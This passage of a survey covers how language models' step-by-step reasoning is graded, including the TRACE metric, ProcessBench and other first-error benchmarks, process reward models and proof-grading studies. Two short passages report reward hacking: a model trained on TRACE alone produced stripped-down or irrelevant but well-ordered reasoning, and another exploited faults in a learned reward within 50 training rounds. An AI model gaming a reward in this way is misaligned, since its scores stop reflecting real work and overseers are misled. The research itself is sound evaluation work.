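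The graph was nearly useless for finding false steps. With GPT-5 Mini's judgements as labels, a second network recognised about two thirds of the redundant steps but only 8% of the steps with clear errors or unsupported claims. This is expected when the text is hidden, because "24 − 10 = 14" and "24 − 10 = 13" have the same premises and so get the same arrows.

### Scoring the roles of sentences

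Another metric uses the order in which the parts of an argument appear, rather than a graph. It is called TRACE but is unrelated to Chang and Chang's format. *TRACE* (Yundong Kim and Heyoung Yang, 2026) takes six roles from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument: claim, data, warrant (the link from data to claim), backing (support for the warrant), qualifier (a hedge) and rebuttal. It adds monitoring (such as noticing a possible error) and evaluation (such as judging a result) from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people think about their own thinking.

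A small classifier gives each sentence one or more of these roles, or none. A fixed rule then computes the score:

TRACE = 0.7 × *V* + 0.3 × *C*

*V* measures how closely each sentence's roles match a list of approved combinations, averaged over the chain. A plain claim gets 1, a hedged claim 0.5, and a sentence that only monitors gets 0. *C* depends on the transitions between neighbouring sentences:

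*C* = ½ × [(good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1]

A transition from data to a claim is good, and one from a hedge to another hedge is bad. If five of ten transitions are good and one is bad, *C* is ½ × (0.4 + 1) = 0.7.

Kim and Yang show a chain by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a chemistry question. It has *V* = 0.90 and *C* = 0.76, so it scores 0.86, but its answer is wrong because it is based on the false assumption that oxygen reacts faster in acid. A chain by GPT-oss-20B reaches the correct psychiatric diagnosis but scores only 0.42. Kim and Yang describe its reasoning as weak and full of hesitation. Yet one of its low-scoring sentences gives a good reason to rule out schizophrenia, which is that the symptoms have lasted only six weeks.

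### Correlation with accuracy and agreement with people

TRACE scores have a correlation of 0.74 with answer accuracy across 273 data points, one for each of seven models on each of 39 benchmarks. Each point pairs a model's average score on a benchmark with its accuracy on that benchmark. Nobody rated the reasoning itself, though three researchers labelled 400 sentences to test the classifier that assigns the roles.

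A score's average can correlate well with accuracy across benchmarks even when the score doesn't distinguish good chains from bad ones. Suppose every chain on an easy benchmark scores about 0.7 and 90% of the answers are correct, while every chain on a hard benchmark scores about 0.5 and 40% are correct. The averages rise together, but the score doesn't help choose between two chains on the same benchmark. Hard questions make models both hesitate and fail, so a count of hesitations can predict failure without assessing the argument.

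Kim and Yang's results suggest this is part of the explanation. Chains with correct answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher on average than chains with wrong ones, depending on the subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 32% of the AIME competition problems correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 92%, yet both had an average TRACE score of 0.58 on them.

The 0.74 correlation is probably too high as well. Kim and Yang tried many sets of good and bad transitions and kept the one whose scores correlated best with benchmark accuracy. They report no result on benchmarks set aside for testing, so the figure has the same weakness as ROSCOE's best-of-many correlations.

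Even for single chains, a grader can predict accuracy well and still disagree with people. A water chain that stopped after step 2 with the answer 10 would be labelled accurate, but an expert would mark it down. An expert might also give some credit to a sound argument with a slip in the last line. These are the cases where grading the reasoning adds something to checking the answer, and a grader fitted to accuracy learns the wrong verdict on them. This applies to LCoT-GV and CoT2Graph too. SocREval's 0.82 on GSM8K, by contrast, measures agreement with experts on individual chains, so it cannot be compared with TRACE's 0.74.

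Kim and Yang come closest to testing preferences by using another model, GPT-4.1, as the judge. TRACE's choice between two responses matched GPT-4.1's 64% of the time in mathematics, 56% in coding and 50% in creative writing.

In a training experiment with TRACE as the only reward, a small model's reasoning chains shrank to a claim and a little evidence. With an extra reward for length, the model wrote well-ordered reasoning that was irrelevant to the question. Adding TRACE to rewards for accuracy and length raised the share of correct answers on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.7%. Scoring structure may therefore be useful alongside checking the answer, but it is a poor substitute for that check.

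### Who checks the graph

Most graph scores depend on arrows drawn by a language model. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested such arrows on 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset that supplies the sub-questions and their dependencies. Such a question might ask for the capital of the country where the author of *Don Quixote* was born. The steps are to find the author (Cervantes), the country (Spain) and the capital (Madrid). An arrow straight from the author to the capital would be a mistake, because the capital depends on the author only through the country.

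In the easiest test, the models received all the steps and only had to connect them. In the hardest, they had to build the whole graph from the question and some paragraphs of text.

| Model | Connecting given steps (F1) | Building the whole graph (share of dependencies recovered) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.61 |
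| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The two columns use different measures, so the drop is only approximate. Longer questions were harder. Llama 3.1 70B recovered 78% of the dependencies for questions with two steps but 34% for those with four.

CoT2Graph uses Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the table, to draw its arrows. These arrows may be better than the model's low score for connecting steps suggests, because the tasks differ and the low score came partly from copying the layout of an example in the prompt. Banfi and colleagues checked 95 pairs of steps against the majority view of three annotators, one of them an AI model, and found 85% agreement. However, the annotators saw a relation in 3 of the 19 pairs for which Llama had found none. A chain of 62 steps, the average for one of their models, has 1,891 pairs. If most of those are unrelated, even a much lower miss rate would leave out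 dozens of arrows. In GraphEval, Gemini 3 Pro judged about 74% of the dependencies in GPT-4o's graphs to be valid.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much wrong arrows affect the answers. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer each sub-question ten times, given the answers it depended on, and combined the results along the arrows into a confidence for the final answer. With the correct graph, this confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 80% of the time, compared with 77% for agreement among ten chains. The method had no such advantage with Qwen3-32B. On 446 questions where Llama's arrows formed a legal graph but contained mistakes, using those arrows instead of the correct ones lowered the F1 score of the answers from 0.66 to 0.60. When the graph was only included in the prompt, the wrong arrows made almost no difference, probably because the model could ignore them.

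A second language model could review the graph before anyone computes a score from it. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this on graphs that people had drawn of the arguments in 112 short texts. They made 404 damaged copies by removing a required field, duplicating a label, pointing an arrow at a missing node or adding a loop. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed each graph three times and at least once caught about 98% of the damaged ones and 97% of those with loops. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it changed its verdict between identical runs on 6.2% of them. Some objections came from misreading a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it.

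An ordinary program found every defect, raised no false alarms and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for Gemini. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and other researchers have found that language models get worse at such checks as graphs grow, so it makes sense to use a program to find loops and missing nodes. But such a program cannot tell whether a premise supports the step it points to. Liu and colleagues could test this support because MuSiQue supplies the correct dependencies, which a newly written chain does not have.

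## Locating the first wrong step

A newly written chain comes with no answer key showing which steps depend on which, but a person can read it and mark the first wrong step. Since late 2024, many researchers have tested graders on this task instead of on overall quality scores. The grader reads a problem and a solution in numbered steps, then names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. For the water chain, the correct answer is step 2.

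### First-error F1

First-error F1, the usual score for this task, is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on fully correct solutions and its accuracy at locating the first error in faulty ones:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on correct solutions) × (accuracy on faulty solutions) / (sum of the two accuracies)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of correct solutions a grader accepts and the share of faulty ones in which it locates the error. A grader that scores 90% on the first and 30% on the second gets 2 × 90 × 30 / 120 = 45, while the ordinary average would be 60. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a grader that approves everything scores 0 instead of 50. Most other research uses "F1" for a combination of precision and recall, so *Hard2Verify* calls this version "Balanced F1".

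A grader gets no credit for naming a neighbouring step, which matters because a mistake often becomes visible only after the step that caused it. For example, a grader might blame step 3 of the water chain, where the wrong answer appears, instead of the earlier step that caused it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) presents a method that separates the step where an error shows from the step where it began. The method located 68% to 81% of first errors in GSM8K solutions, depending on the model, compared with 58% to 78% for PARC.

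### Why the task stops at the first error

Suppose a solution calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, and then does correct algebra with the 2. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProcessBench* that people can reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are correct. PARC calls such steps accumulation errors. Hard2Verify's annotators had to mark any step derived from a mistake as wrong, while ROSCOE's had to ignore arithmetic mistakes carried over from earlier steps.

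Some researchers turn a first-error label into a label for every step by counting every step after the error as wrong. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) does this but acknowledges that the assumption may not match real reasoning. It would mislabel a correct later step that depends only on the question. Asking only for the first error avoids this problem but ignores any separate later mistakes.

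### How people labelled ProcessBench

ProcessBench, the best-known test of this kind, has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K (400 solutions), MATH (1,000), and two collections of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Half of the solutions in each of the four sets have a correct final answer, though many of those still contain a wrong step.

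The models divided their solutions into paragraphs in very different ways, so Zheng and colleagues had another model redo the paragraph breaks. They then recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who had to pass an exam. Even these annotators hesitated over olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which the graders do not get.

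Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded solutions that never received three matching answers, and about 30% of solutions were dropped during annotation. The test therefore covers the clearer cases, as REVEAL does.

The agreement figures allow a rough estimate of a single annotator's performance. For faulty Omni-MATH solutions, the first three annotators all agreed on 47.8%, one of four dissented on 25.6%, and two of five dissented on 26.6%. The average annotator therefore matched the final label about 83% of the time. For correct solutions, the rate is about 94%, and the two rates together give a first-error F1 of 88. The same calculation gives about 90 for OlympiadBench, 92 for MATH and 94 for GSM8K. These estimates are somewhat high because each annotator's own vote helped decide the label.

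In the first tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9 over the four parts. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, averaged 71.5, and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. The best process reward model then available averaged only 42.1. Nearly every grader did worse on the olympiad problems than on GSM8K.

### Whether ProcessBench still separates strong graders

Two years later, o1-mini's 87.9 is still the highest score in the comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026). This is weak evidence about current models, because all the prompted graders compared there date from 2024. Researchers in 2026 have mostly used ProcessBench to compare small models and training methods, and it still works well for that. For example, Zhou and colleagues measured 25.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 69.9 for Qwen3-8B with the same prompt.

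A small check of a much newer model suggests that ProcessBench is of little further use for evaluating strong graders. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to find errors in other models' solutions. The researchers first tested it on 200 ProcessBench solutions, half from GSM8K and half from MATH. It accepted 97 of 100 correct solutions and located the exact error in 85 of 100 faulty ones, for an F1 of 90.6. It was off by one step in another nine faulty solutions.

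Claude had the reference solution and answer. Without either, o1-mini averaged about 97% on correct solutions and 86% on faulty ones across the same two parts of ProcessBench. Both models seem to be close to the limit set by the labels, since a single annotator is estimated to score about 98% and 89% on these problems. That explanation is more plausible than two years of progress in mathematics making no difference to grading. With only 100 faulty solutions, the margin of error is about seven points either way. On the olympiad parts, o1-mini's scores of 87.2 and 82.4 were already within six points of the annotator estimates. Differences of a few points between strong graders on ProcessBench may therefore reflect disputable labels more than skill.

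### Training a process reward model

To make a process reward model, researchers usually start with a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next piece of text with a small one that produces a score. The model reads the problem and the solution, and gives a probability that each step is correct. If *r*ₜ is the probability for step *t*, the probability that the first error is at step *j* is:

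P(first error at *j*) = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − *r*ⱼ)

Suppose a model gives the three steps of the water chain probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.6 of being correct. The probability that step 2 is the first error is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the probability that there is no error is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.11. Training raises the probability of the labelled position. At test time, researchers often just treat the first step that scores below a cut-off such as 0.5 as the first error.

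The labels can come from people, from continuations or from another language model. The main source of human labels is PRM800K, a public collection of step labels for MATH problems. Continuation labels are utility labels like Math-Shepherd's, which mark a step as good if any attempt to finish the solution from it succeeds. A model can also be trained on the share of attempts that succeed. When the labels come from another language model, that model reads the solution and judges every step.

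In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. The table gives first-error F1 on ProcessBench. The last column shows how often each scorer, choosing among eight solutions, picked one with the correct answer, averaged over seven other test sets.

| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Best-of-8 |
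|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Continuations (their own) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Scorers trained on human labels did best with the fewest examples, and they also did well on olympiad problems even though the labels covered only MATH. Scorers trained on continuation labels did well on GSM8K but very poorly on hard problems. Continuation labelling can mark a wrong step as correct if the model later recovers from it, and can mark a correct step as wrong if all eight attempts to finish a hard problem fail. The second error may explain why the scorer trained on the researchers' own continuations accepted only 41% of correct OlympiadBench solutions,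 while the one trained on a language model's labels accepted 97%.

These differences barely appear in the last column, where all four scorers are within 1.6 points of one another. None beats choosing the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. Best-of-8 counts a selected solution as a success whenever its answer is correct, so a scorer is not penalized for approving bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

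ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions that have a correct answer but a wrong step. The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on human labels in 28.2%. Zhang and colleagues also examined several published scorers. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that these scorers had partly learned to judge the answer.

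To get better labels without more human work, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which labels from continuations and from a language model put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked about as well as training on all the language model's labels. Scorers built this way, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72B version, reached 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the strongest scorer overall in its tests, although a new training method beat it on MATH.

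### Newer training methods

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use no step labels or correct answers in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They write a plus sign after each step before a possible error and a minus sign after the error, then measure the probability a language model assigns to those signs. For the water chain, a plus after step 1 and a minus after step 2 should be more probable than a plus after all three steps. They place several marked solutions one after another, so that the probabilities for each solution also depend on the ones before it. They then train a second copy of the model to choose error positions that give the signs a high probability.

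The model may simply reward consistency. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the joint score could be high whenever all the solutions had the same error position, whether or not it was right, so they had to add a correction.

With Qwen2.5-14B, the trained scorer beat direct use of the same sign probabilities by 8.5 to 13.3 F1 points on the four parts of ProcessBench, averaging 48.4 against 37.2. But the same Qwen model scored 52.2 without extra training when Zheng and colleagues had it write eight critiques of each solution and took the majority verdict. The new scorer needs much less computation per solution, but it is no better at locating errors than prompting with a majority vote.

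Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their unsupervised scorer may perform worse than the best supervised ones on this task, but argue that it is still useful as a training reward. In one experiment, a model trained with a scorer that had learned from human labels began exploiting faults in the reward after fewer than 50 rounds of training. This did not happen with the unsupervised scorer.

GPRM lets the grader read ahead. For each step, the grader is given the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and all the later steps. It then writes a short analysis before giving a verdict. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that adding the later steps cut the share of solutions in which the grader flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute this largely to detours that look like mistakes until a later step uses them.

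The 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8 on ProcessBench. The paper reports a gain of 5.4 points over a strong baseline, but the lead over the best competitor in the same table is 1.5 points. That competitor, GenPRM-7B, is another trained grader and scored 74.3. The table omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3 but is about five times larger.

### Trained scorers and prompted graders on the same solutions

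ProcessBench makes it possible to compare both kinds of grader directly. These are first-error F1 scores from Zheng and colleagues, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and the GPRM paper:

| Grader | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
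| GPRM-14B | Trained | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 72.2 | 74.8 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Trained | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

Training a model to grade greatly improves its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.9 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to grade, 56.5 after training on human labels and 73.5 after training on the filtered automatic labels. The 72B model rose from 45.5 to 78.3 with training. A prompted model can still outscore a trained one if it is better at mathematics or reasons at length before giving its verdict, as o1-mini does.

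Zhou and colleagues argue that trained graders go out of date quickly. Qwen3-8B, a general model released in 2025, comes within four points of a specialised scorer of similar size built on the previous generation of models. But training also helps newer models. On Hard2Verify, the general model gpt-oss-20B scored 31.4 with little reasoning, and a version trained to grade scored 41.5. When Zhou and colleagues also adjusted the trained grader's strictness, it reached 51.1.

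### Tests built from inserted errors

Two other tests sort mistakes by type. To get the many examples of each type that this requires, researchers have a language model insert errors into correct solutions. One of them, PRMBench, has 6,216 cases with an average of 13.4 steps. Its original solutions come from PRM800K, the inserted errors are of nine types, and people checked the results.

PRMBench's main metric, the PRM-score, covers every step, unlike first-error F1. It averages the F1 for recognising correct steps and the F1 for recognising wrong steps. In the table published with GPRM, GPT-4o scores 66.8, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 65.5, o1-mini 68.8 and GPRM-14B 74.6. GPRM leads o1-mini by about six points here but trails it by 12 on ProcessBench. One possible reason is that GPRM's training included inserted errors, which may resemble those in PRMBench more than they resemble the mistakes models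 make on their own.

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by which of six reasoning patterns they occur in. The patterns are loosely based on ideas attributed to Socrates, and the benchmark's 2,995 reasoning chains cover 20 more specific types of error.

| Pattern | What the step does | Chains | Average position of first error | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
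| Transformation | Restates the problem | 313 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Decomposition | Splits it into parts or makes a plan | 463 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Regathering | Collects the facts and principles needed | 463 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Deduction | Draws a conclusion from premises | 926 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Verification | Checks earlier steps and corrects them | 215 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Integration | Combines earlier conclusions | 615 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

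If a model planned to solve the water problem by adding "the girl's share and the boy's share", that would be an error of decomposition, because the plan leaves out a girl. If it found all three shares but left one out of the total, that would be an error of integration.

To build the test, the researchers trained a model to write solutions with each step tagged by pattern. They kept the solutions that had the right answer and that GPT-4o judged correct at every step. GPT-4o then rewrote each one to include a chosen type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the error was present, of the right type and not too obvious, and accepted 92.7% of the rewritten solutions. Three volunteers checked a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time.

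The overall figures below are PRM-scores, and the other columns show accuracy on correct and wrong steps.

| Grader | Kind | Overall | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Prompted | 75.7 | 82.6% | 69.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted | 73.8 | 83.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 73.5 | 83.6% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 70.8 | 83.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained | 68.0 | 90.8% | 42.9% |
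| Math-Shepherd | Trained | 64.4 | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | Trained | 61.9 | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Trained | 43.6 | 22.7% | 93.0% |

Every prompted grader beat every trained scorer. Li and colleagues see this as a weakness of trained scorers, and suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best of the trained scorers because it learned from the human labels in PRM800K. But its developers say they trained it on filtered automatic labels. The trained scorers are also all small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

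Both kinds of grader did worse on transformation, decomposition and regathering than on the other patterns. Li and colleagues suspect that training data contains too few examples of these three. The position of the errors could also explain the difference. A mistake in restating the problem usually comes in the first or second step and makes about four steps wrong, while an integration error comes near the end and affects two. Since the score counts every step, a grader that overlooks errors carried over from earlier steps loses more on the early patterns.

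Redundant steps were also hard to catch. GPT-4o scored 88.7 on unsound integration but only 52.7 on redundant integration. A redundant step can be true and follow logically, so a grader looking for mistakes may pass it.

A high score on either test does not yet show that a grader agrees with people about natural mistakes. A language model wrote the errors in both tests, and two of the graders also helped to make Socratic-PRMBench. In that test, any original mistake that GPT-4o overlooked counts as a correct step, and errors that Gemini failed to recognise were left out. On PERL, inserted errors were much easier for GPT-4o to label than natural ones.

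### Long chains and agents

The solutions in ProcessBench average about seven steps. Reasoning models write much longer chains, with false starts and corrections. DeltaBench (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether graders can find errors in such chains. It uses output from models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

Later tests apply the same idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compares labels from 20 models with human labels for the steps of agents that use tools. It reports the share of all steps labelled correctly and, separately, the share of runs in which the grader found the same first error as people. The second figure avoids two problems with the first, in which long runs count for more and one early mistake can affect many later labels. *Where Do Deep-Research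 Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) has the grader identify the span of an agent's record that contains the error.

Skill at grading mathematics seems to carry over partly to grading agents. GPRM-14B, which was trained on mathematics, found the earliest wrong step in 54% of runs on Agent Error Bench. GPT-4.1 found it in 28% with a direct prompt and 45% with a debugging method designed for agents. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends first-error F1 to logic and science, with nine subject areas.

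### Hard problems without a final answer

Most ProcessBench problems have a short answer, which a grader may recognise or work out. Hard2Verify mainly uses problems that ask for a proof or another open-ended response. It draws 80 problems from ten recent olympiad-level competitions, with solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Removing badly formatted responses left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps.

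Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled every step with access to the official solutions. The labels then went through three rounds of review, and the work took more than 500 hours in total. A step counted as wrong if it cited a result without stating it properly or justifying it, or if it depended on an earlier mistake. The annotators marked 42% of the steps as wrong. The published accuracies imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout, so a grader's verdict on one correct solution changes its accuracy on correct solutions by more than two percentage points.

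The table compares first-error F1 on the two tests for graders that have taken both, with some newer models for reference.

| Grader | Kind | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted | – | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted | – | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | – | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompted | – | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained | 73.5 | 32.5 |
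| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompted | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

Llama 3.3 70B located the first error in about 1% of the faulty solutions, because it accepted almost everything. The trained scorers lost about half their score but held up better than prompted models of the same generation.

Random guessing would score about 10 on this task, so *Hard2Verify* is too harsh when it describes scores like 37 as well below random guessing, which it puts at 50. A grader that rejected half the solutions at random and then picked a random step in each as the first error would usually pick the wrong step. With about nine steps per solution, it would locate about 5% of the errors, which gives the score of about 10.

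Scores also depend on how researchers ask for the verdict. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro label every step and took the first one it marked wrong, its score rose from 52.5 to 62.8. GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers suggest that labelling each step makes a model check more closely, which helps only if it can follow the mathematics. Longer reasoning also helped gpt-oss-20B, which scored 59.7 at labelling every step with little reasoning and 70.9 with a lot. A vote among up to 16 quick attempts hardly helped.

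Some of the remaining disagreements are about how much a proof must justify. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, but the annotators marked it incomplete.

A newer method, described in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make such gaps easier to see. A model rewrites a proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each block on its own, assuming that any earlier results the block uses are correct. Another call to the model decides which objections are serious and matches them to the original steps.

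They ran this procedure eight times on each Hard2Verify solution with GPT-5.4 mini and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps. A direct prompt, pooled over eight runs in the same way, caught about as many but raised more false alarms. The 90% can't be compared with GPT-5's 69.7, which covers only the first wrong step in each solution and counts false alarms against the grader.

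## Agreement with experts on proofs and research judgement

Mathematicians also mark proofs as wholes, because finding the first wrong step isn't enough to judge a proof's quality. The error may be a slip in the second line that is easy to repair, or a gap near the end that contains the whole difficulty of the problem. Several studies compare a language model's marks with those of mathematicians.

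### How experts mark a proof

The simplest way to grade a proof is to mark it valid or invalid. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collects more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and evaluated by people, including solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its US counterpart. The researchers used the collection to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether a proof is correct. It matched Gemini 2.5 Pro and came close to GPT-5, the best model in their tests, so a few thousand human evaluations can make up for a large difference in model size.

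Olympiad markers use a scale from 0 to 7, which allows partial credit. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test based on university-level proofs, uses six marks between 0 and 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure gets 0.25, and one with oversights in its presentation gets 0.9. Two graders who find the same fault can therefore give very different marks if they disagree about how serious it is.

Experts agree much more often on the result of a proof than on its reasoning. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level problems, several mathematicians independently graded answers to 18 questions. In 144 pairwise comparisons of their grades, they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty and 68.9% on whether the answer showed mathematical insight. Two people who each ticked "incorrect logic" for a random half of the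 answers would agree 50% of the time, so 66.7% may not be far above chance. The comparisons also exclude cases where either grader was unsure. However, the mathematicians who normally grade each question know its subject better than the extra graders did, so their marks may be more reliable than these figures suggest.

QEDBench tried to reduce such disagreement by matching 48 experts to problems in the fields in which they publish. Two experts marked each proof where possible, and a third settled any disagreement. The work took more than 1,000 hours. This should give better marks, but a settled mark no longer shows how far apart the first two experts were. A grader whose mark differs from the settled one by a quarter of the scale may have made a bad mistake, or it may have agreed with the expert who was overruled.

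### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

A reference solution is one correct proof. A marking scheme divides the points among the parts of a proof, and lists errors that lose points and work that earns none. Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive whole number n. The reference solution might factorise the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. One of them is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, so the product is divisible by 6. The scheme might give two points for the factorisation, two for divisibility by 3, two for divisibility by 2 and one for the conclusion, but none for testing small values of n.

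Without the marking scheme, a grader could understand a half-finished proof perfectly and still disagree with the experts about the mark, because the mathematics doesn't determine whether the factorisation is worth two points or three. The reference solution helps by putting a correct proof in the prompt, so the grader doesn't have to find one. SocREval, by contrast, needs GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and a mistake in that solution can make the grade wrong.

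Both aids can also make a grader too rigid. Another way to prove the claim is to start from n = 1, where the expression is 0, and show that it grows by 3n(n + 1) each time n increases by 1. This increase is divisible by 6 because n(n + 1) is even. The proof is complete without factorising n³ − n, so a grader that applied the scheme literally would withhold two points.

Researchers have worded grading prompts differently to deal with this problem. The prompt in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) includes both aids and a warning that the reference is "not necessarily the only valid solution", but it also includes the instruction "You must follow this scheme when assigning points." A version of this prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) makes the scheme "advisory guidance, not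 a script", so the second proof should get full marks.

*QED-Nano* (2026), a study that trained a small model to write proofs, compares five grading prompts. The strict prompt requires the grader to follow the marking scheme, but later describes the scheme as advisory and ranks mathematical validity above it. Under those instructions, a model could reasonably give the second proof either 5 or 7. The prompt is therefore part of the marking standard, and agreement figures may differ between these prompts even with the same model and proofs.

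A language model can disagree badly with human graders even when it has a reference solution and a rubric. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on grading students' proofs, with the instructor's solution and the rubric in the prompt. Two copies of the model graded each answer, and a third chose the better grading. The researchers compared the results with the choices of a graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant. The table gives the percentage agreement for three of the five subproblems.

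| Subproblem | The two assistants | Graduate assistant and model | Undergraduate assistant and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| B | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| E | 93% | 33% | 33% |

On subproblem A, the model was as good as a second assistant. On E, it agreed with each assistant only a third of the time, although they almost always agreed with each other. Judging from the percentages, there were about 30 submissions per subproblem. The 95% interval for agreement between the graduate assistant and the model on E runs from 20% to 47%, so chance can't explain the gap. Ambiguity in the rubric isn't a good explanation either, because the assistants applied it consistently. Testing the model only on A would not have revealed the problem on E.

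### Good averages and wrong marks

The highest published agreement figures for proofs come from comparing average marks. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and a prompted grader called ProofAutoGrader. Human experts had marked 840 solutions, 60 from each of 14 public models. The Pearson correlation between the models' average marks from the experts and from the grader was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line.

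A grader's average marks can correlate strongly with an expert's even when many of its individual marks are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a grader's marks typically miss the expert's by 2 points out of 7, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 30 proofs, the error in the average shrinks to about 2/√30 = 0.37 points. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correlation will be about 0.97. The grader would rank the models almost perfectly, but it could easily give a student's proof 5 points instead of 7.

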